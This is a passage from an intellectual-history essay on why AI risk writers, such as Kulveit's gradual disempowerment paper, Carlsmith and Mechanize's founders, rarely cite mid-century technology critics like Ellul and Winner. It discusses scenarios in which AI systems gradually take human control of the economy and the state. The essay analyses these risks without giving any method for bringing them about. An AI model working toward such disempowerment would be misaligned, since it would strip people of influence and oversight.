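| Heinlein | 14 / 20 | 41% | 5 / 21 | 19% |

All three predicted technology better than its effects on society: together they were right about 51% of the time on technology and 35% on its effects. Predictions about effects may have been harder to make, or harder to score. But the critics wrote almost entirely about effects on society, so it would be unfair to expect them to match Asimov's accuracy on technology such as telephones. Arb ranked predictions about culture as the least relevant to Karnofsky's question, which is one reason nobody working on it would have thought of Ellul.

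Karnofsky concluded that the record was mediocre but far from hopeless. He thought people had enough reason to take forecasts about AI seriously even if they could not tell whether the forecasts were as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's. He said much the same about *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not the founder of cybernetics), whose forecasts were right about 45% of the time. Muehlhauser had called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that very overconfident people can still have interesting ideas that often turn out right. By that standard, a reader would discount Ellul's certainty but still consider his ideas.

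The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he checked had a poor record. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. An admirer had credited Kurzweil with 86%, citing a list of predictions that Luu then checked himself. Scores evidently depend a great deal on the scorer. Heinlein said in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth twelve years later. Arb marked the prediction wrong, and a reader on LessWrong objected.

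Luu thought that the worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew little about the particular subject. Philosophers had made a similar complaint about Ellul's use of technique, so Luu's post gives a reason to distrust Ellul. But Luu's examples of big ideas include environmental doomsday and Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. The eleven entries in his opening list range from Buckminster Fuller to Bill Gates and include none of the critics.

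Later attempts to assess past predictions did not add the critics. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried to have language models find and score predictions. On one article by Asimov, a model matched ten predictions to Arb's and gave seven of them the same score as Arb had. Spicer was unsure whether this would work on texts whose predictions are only implied, as most of Ellul's are. A forum post, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, asked readers for candidates. The names under it include Einstein, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Napoleon, but no critic of technology.

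Karnofsky and Luu both published in 2022, after nearly all the texts that leave the critics out, so their scores can't have caused those omissions. Yudkowsky's childhood reading is a better example of failed forecasts putting a writer off, but those forecasts came from the Ehrlichs and the Club of Rome, who gave figures a reader could check. He doesn't extend the complaint to Ellul or Mumford.

### Good's missed date

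AI risk writers regularly cite I. J. Good, although he got a date badly wrong. In his mid-1960s paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he warned of an "intelligence explosion" from self-improving machines. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Critch and Krueger, Hendrycks, and Critch and Russell all cite him. Turing missed a date too. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years a computer would often pass for a human in a five-minute conversation, but this took a couple of decades longer.

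A wrong forecast alone therefore did not stop writers from citing an author. The comparison is a little unfair to anyone who did object to Ellul's record, because Good was wrong only about the timing. In 2014 a reader could believe that the intelligence explosion was still to come and that Good had described it correctly. Ellul was wrong about which kind of society would come out ahead, so a later date would not make his forecast correct.

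Ellul's mistake about dictatorships does not undermine most of the argument about competition. He said that states copy whatever makes their rivals strong, but he was wrong about what that would be. Christiano and Critch needed only the claim that states copy their rivals. They could have cited Ellul for it and ignored his forecast, much as AI risk writers cite Good for the intelligence explosion and ignore the date he predicted.

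## Who engaged with the critics after 2023, and what it changed

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest statement so far of the worry about competition that Christiano and Critch had raised. The paper cites none of the six mid-century critics, though of all AI risk papers it was the most likely to cite Ellul or Winner, because it is about whole societies slipping out of human control. Its co-author David Krueger had also worked with Critch on their 2020 research agenda, which drew on several sociologists.

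Other writers named some of the mid-century critics after 2023, but naming a critic is much weaker evidence of influence than changing an argument because of one.

### Kulveit's paper and its sources

A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, which uses the word "position" for papers that defend a view. The title is blunter than the earlier one, but the abstract makes the same argument.

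Kulveit and colleagues think people keep institutions responsive to them in two ways: explicitly, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and by being needed. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a company has to offer conditions that workers will accept. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI is plotting against people. The losses also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich without workers can spend the money on changing laws and opinions. Eventually, people might permanently lose any real say over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues proposed some ways to slow this down but admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

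This theory can explain the long improvement in French lives after 1954, which was one of the difficulties for Ellul's. On Kulveit's account, people did well because firms and governments still needed them, and the improvement will end when they are no longer needed. This argument is closer to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil revenue to neglect their citizens, than to anything in *The Technological Society*. So Kulveit and his co-authors did more than repeat Ellul without credit.

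The January version does cite Allan Dafoe, the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. McLuhan is the most surprising of the three, because he was a professor of English who wrote in aphorisms, and scholars often call him a determinist too. His *Understanding Media* came out in 1964, the same year as the English edition of Ellul's book. Authors who cite McLuhan can hardly have objected to Ellul's field, the age of his work or its lack of equations. But McLuhan sounded much more cheerful than Ellul, and technologists already knew of him because *Wired* had named him its patron saint in 1993. Giddens's ideas are closer to those of the critics. In 1990, he compared modern society to a juggernaut that people can steer to some extent but that may run out of control.

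Kulveit and his co-authors also omit Wiener, perhaps because they were not writing about one machine with the wrong purpose. If they chose predecessors to suit their argument, it is odd that they left out the critics whose work suited it best. They may have thought the original works unnecessary because Dafoe had restated the critics' theory.

Newcomers to the subject are unlikely to hear of the critics from its reading lists either. Jason Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (May 2026), written after Collins took a course with BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, recommends nineteen texts. Ten cover the main argument, and the oldest of these is Christiano's 2019 post. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also starts with Christiano and then turns to Kulveit. Collins's other nine texts are about what automation does to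 the people who work with it. The oldest is "Ironies of Automation" (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who handle only the emergencies get too little practice to handle them well. In a 1999 experiment, also on the list, people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none.

Collins warns that his list reflects his own outlook, and he does look further back in his introduction. There he mentions Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the judgment of clinicians with simple formulas and came out in 1954, the same year as Ellul's book in French. Later research has shown that such formulas can do better in some fields. This is almost a laboratory version of what Ellul called automatism, because once a formula predicts better than the expert, the expert has little left to decide. Collins has often argued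 for handing more decisions to AI, but he also fears that competition will push people out of decisions altogether. The older work he recommends on this risk is mostly experimental psychology, whose claims a reader can check, and this fits the weaker version of the preference for formal models.

### Carlsmith on C. S. Lewis

One AI risk writer devoted a whole essay to a mid-century opponent of technological power, though the opponent was not one of the six. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, had written a well-known report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. In January 2024, Carlsmith published "On the abolition of man", about a short book that the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis had based on lectures he gave in 1943.

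Lewis argued that power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. A generation that could shape its descendants however it liked would be the strongest in history, and everyone born later would be weaker. Even in that generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called conditioners, would hold the power. He thought that people who had stepped outside traditional morality to redesign it would have only their impulses to guide them.

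Hans Jonas later made a similar complaint about parents who redesign their children, and Bostrom replied in 2005 that later generations could undo whatever they disliked. Carlsmith paid more attention to this worry because it applies directly to AI alignment. Researchers who choose the values of very powerful machines may also be choosing the values that govern the future, which makes them somewhat like Lewis's conditioners.

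Carlsmith rejected Lewis's claim that people who do not believe in an objective moral law are bound to become tyrants. He imagined someone creating a person called Bob and choosing his motives and way of reasoning. Carlsmith argued that this does not take away Bob's freedom, because his freedom consists of those motives and that reasoning. Lewis would have agreed that a maker can leave his creatures free, since he believed God had done so, but he would probably not have agreed that they stay free if the maker picks their motives to get particular choices. Carlsmith still asked, as Lewis had, what would make influence over the future tyrannical, and he looked for part of the answer in pluralism and tolerance.

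Two months later, Carlsmith's *On green* discussed "green", an outlook named after a colour in a trading card game. Someone with this outlook respects things as they are and is slow to take control of them. Carlsmith contrasted it with "deep atheism", his term for a basic distrust of both nature and intelligence, which he found in Yudkowsky. Heidegger wanted something similar to green in place of enframing.

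These essays are strong evidence against the simplest version of the tone explanation. Lewis was at least as hostile to technological ambition as Ellul, and openly religious, but Carlsmith still argued with him at length, in essays written for people who worry about AI. In October 2024, Carlsmith lectured on the series to computer science students in a Stanford class on AI alignment. Lewis also influenced Carlsmith's own argument. However, Lewis feared that a small group would have too much control, whereas Ellul and Winner feared that nobody had any. Carlsmith's essay on Lewis therefore added little to the argument about competition.

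### Determinists who were pleased about it

In October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) drew the opposite moral from a theory much like the critics'. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the future of civilisation. They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. The three run Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, and previously worked at the research group Epoch AI.

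The three founders based this partly on the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs had been separated from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, money, tax officials and a professional army when the Spanish arrived. The founders also argued that societies give up a technology only if they have a good substitute for it. America could limit nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but several countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They admitted that human cloning looks like an exception, but answered that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

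Barnett and colleagues then wrote that any country that refuses AI "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". Robert K. Merton had pointed out the same reasoning in Ellul's work for American readers in 1964. Barnett and colleagues quoted Merton, but for his finding that several people usually make the same scientific discovery independently, and they named none of the critics. They expected full automation to bring longer lives and great wealth, told readers "We should be glad", and ended with an advertisement for software engineering jobs.

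Their essay drew several replies, some from people close to the work on gradual disempowerment. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) compared the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help workers rather than replace them, so both sides were defending their businesses. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, read Drago's draft.

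Drago pointed out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although slaves could have pushed carts. He also called the founders' thesis unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive. Readers of Ellul had been making that complaint since the 1960s. It is only partly fair here, because the founders did specify that the technology must offer a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Anyone can test that condition by judging the advantage before they know whether people adopted the technology.

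Drago thought it odd to recruit people for something inevitable, and noted that Calvin and Marx had done the same. But Mechanize's founders claimed only that they could bring about full automation sooner, which is consistent with hiring people to do it. Drago made a stronger point by quoting Barnett's own guess, from earlier in 2025, of a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years. Mechanize expected governments to share the wealth. Drago answered that most governments that live on oil do not share their wealth well because they have little need of their citizens, which is also Kulveit's argument.

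Drago cited Dafoe's 2015 paper on determinism in a footnote but did not cite Ellul or Winner. Another reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, accepted the label. It called "technodeterminism" "a term of abuse in STS circles" but obviously correct, and gave the example of societies that farm with ploughs, which reward physical strength and tend to be more patriarchal than those that farm with hoes. It gave the same reason for fearing AI, since rulers who do not need anyone's labour have little reason to treat people well. It also argued that how a change happens matters even if the outcome is fixed. Canada and India were both going to leave the British Empire, but hundreds of thousands of people died when India left. Its writer plainly knew that specialists look down on determinism, yet neither cited the classic determinists nor disowned them. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that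 the critics went uncited because of their poor standing.

The argument continued on LessWrong, where *Human agency at stake* accepted that automation is inevitable but blamed economic inequality for the loss of human agency. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, August 2025) had already argued that prominent debates about the future of AI are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. The dispute over Mechanize fits that description well, since much of it was about Aztec carts, oil states and the British Empire. People were using a good deal of history to debate the critics' main question, but mostly without referring to the critics.

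### Jedlička's charge of determinism

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, brought Winner into the debate on gradual disempowerment as an example of a mistaken view. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examined Kulveit's paper and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects lesser harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to build up until a society can no longer recover. Jedlička thinks both scenarios are technologically determinist at heart. He took his definition of determinism from Dafoe and cited Winner's *Autonomous Technology* for the view that technology develops on its own and overpowers society. He said this view is wrong about much of human history. His reference list, several pages long, does not include Ellul, Mumford, Marcuse or Heidegger.

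Jedlička made a better objection about feedback. Positive feedback strengthens a change, and negative feedback opposes it, as a thermostat does. He found plenty of positive feedback in both scenarios but no negative feedback. In his view, the scenarios describe people who watch their society slide towards disaster and hardly react.

He listed several ways in which they might react:

- People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true, much as customers who think a bank is failing can make it fail.
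- Those who lose by a technology organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI.
- Countries differ in their institutions. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI quite differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would reach every country in the same form.
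- Some people will resent AI systems that limit their choices, while others will become attached to them.

Jedlička used the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's expectations of very powerful AI become strong enough to change how it develops, which could happen before any such AI exists. A prediction that machines will take over might then turn out false because it frightened people into stopping them. He did not claim to know how such a conflict would end. He granted that a government might suppress it and become stronger, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before anyone revolted, and that humanity might not be as lucky with AI as it was with earlier technologies.

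Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that they had not forgotten negative feedback, because their subject is its disappearance. People push back through votes, strikes and boycotts, which work largely because somebody needs the people involved. In the two-firm game, a firm that earned 50 a year gained 10 by automating. If its workers threatened a year-long strike against automation, they would be threatening to stop whatever part of the output they still produced. While people did all the work, the strike would cost the firm 50, so the threat would be enough to deter it. Once people did only a fifth of the work, the strike would cost 10, no more than the firm stood to gain. Below that share, the firm would do better to automate and accept the strike.

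The English machine-breakers don't help Jedlička's case much either, because they lost even though the mills still needed thousands of workers. The film writers did better, and they struck while studios still needed their scripts. So the disagreement is largely about timing. Jedlička's strongest point is that people can see AI coming and may act while they still have something to withhold. Kulveit's argument doesn't rule that out, and Kulveit also proposes ways to slow the process down, which a strict determinist would be unlikely to do.

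*Autonomous Technology* contains another reply, which neither side used. People resist only if they still want what they are losing, and Winner thought that large technical systems change what people want, a process he called reverse adaptation. Jedlička came close to this when he predicted that people who depend on AI for work, care or company will become "AI-loyalists" and defend it. He based the idea partly on psychologists' theories of attachment and not on Winner, whom he cited only on determinism. He also thought of the loyalists as one side in a political conflict, but if Winner was right, nearly everyone could become a loyalist and there would be no conflict.

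### Resistance and alternatives

Winner himself was still writing about Ellul. In *Effective Resistance to Technology*, Winner (2024) told the International Jacques Ellul Society that Ellul described the problem brilliantly but never proposed what to do about any particular machine, such as abandoning it, opposing it or building something different. Marx, by comparison, wrote a call to action, the *Communist Manifesto*, as well as *Capital*. Winner said that one might expect Ellul's work to fit well into discussions of AI, but that it has too few concrete examples to guide anyone who wants to resist AI or build an alternative. He did think Ellul's books date less easily because they mention so few devices.

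Some of Winner's examples show that resistance alone can fail. In the 1770s, Indian people set fire to the straw roofs of the Spanish mission at San Luis Obispo, California, Winner's home town, and the priests rebuilt the roofs in clay. He preferred the movement against nuclear power, whose activists also worked on renewable alternatives. He complained that people now judge what makes a good education by the merits of digital tools, instead of asking what education is for. This is close to his 1977 point about college entrance tests. He did not mention Bostrom, Christiano or anyone else who fears losing control of AI, so the two groups were still neglecting each other.

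Winner's complaint may help explain the missing citations. AI risk writers usually want to end their papers with something to do, such as research directions or policies. Ellul offered little of this beyond a general ethics of nonpower and, in his religious books, faith. But this can explain only why nobody cited him for remedies. Christiano's 2019 post offered hardly any remedies, and Kulveit and his coauthors admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, yet both works are core reading on Collins's list.

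Drago offered roughly what Winner had asked for. He wanted engineers to practise differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones or compete with them. He proposed AI that helps people do their jobs, systems that belong to a single user and act only for them, and very capable tools for narrow tasks. His model was renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal. Winner had used the same example a year earlier, but Drago did not cite Winner. He credited the idea of differential development to several people in and around the field, including Bostrom in "Existential Risks".

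The comparison with energy has a weakness. Solar panels can replace a coal plant because customers get the same electricity from both, but a tool that helps an accountant can replace a fully automatic accountant only if the human part of the work is worth its cost. Drago thinks it will be for a long time, possibly for good. He admits that the market for such tools depends on ordinary people having money, so it could collapse if too many of them lose their jobs first. Ellul would have objected more generally to using more technique to solve a problem that technique created.

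In an essay for Palladium, a magazine about governance, Evan Zimmerman (2026) named more of the critics than anyone else in these debates but took less from them. Zimmerman, who runs an AI startup and a venture capital firm, presented Ellul, Heidegger and Mumford as modern versions of the people who told stories about Icarus and the Golem. He found Ellul "extreme enough to make one mad" and mentioned the Unabomber in the same sentence. He accepted that each technology opens the way to others and that people rarely leave one unused. But he thought that chance plays too large a part for technology's course to be determined, and that people can always build something new.

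Zimmerman meant to be encouraging when he wrote that if we become cogs in a machine, "we can build cogs to replace ourselves". Kulveit and his co-authors would consider this a fair summary of the danger, since they expect people to lose their influence when machines take over the work that others needed them for. Zimmerman also quoted the line from the poet Hölderlin that Heidegger placed near the end of "The Question Concerning Technology", about a saving power that grows where the danger is. He concluded that the way out may be "through". Heidegger, however, hoped for help from reflection and art, not from further inventions. Zimmerman named the critics and quoted them several times, but an optimist would have reached the same conclusion without them.

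### What changed and what did not

- Vocabulary: AI risk writers gained a name, gradual disempowerment, for a danger close to the one the critics had described, and some began to discuss determinism openly. They got the term mostly from Dafoe or from sociologists. None of them took up "technique" or "reverse adaptation".
- Objections: Authors of the gradual scenarios now face the charge that sociologists had brought against Ellul, that he underrated people's ability to shape technology. People who work on alignment face Lewis's question about tyranny over the future, because Carlsmith put it to them.
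- Remedies: Drago's plan to build competing technologies resembles Winner's, but it came from Bostrom's circle and the history of solar power. Ellul's ethics of nonpower found no new supporters among these writers.
- Citations: AI risk writers were willing to cite McLuhan, Giddens and Lewis, but the people who named Ellul, Mumford, Heidegger or Winner wrote from outside the field, and Jedlička and Zimmerman did so mainly to disagree. Nobody in these debates changed an argument about competition because of one of the six critics.
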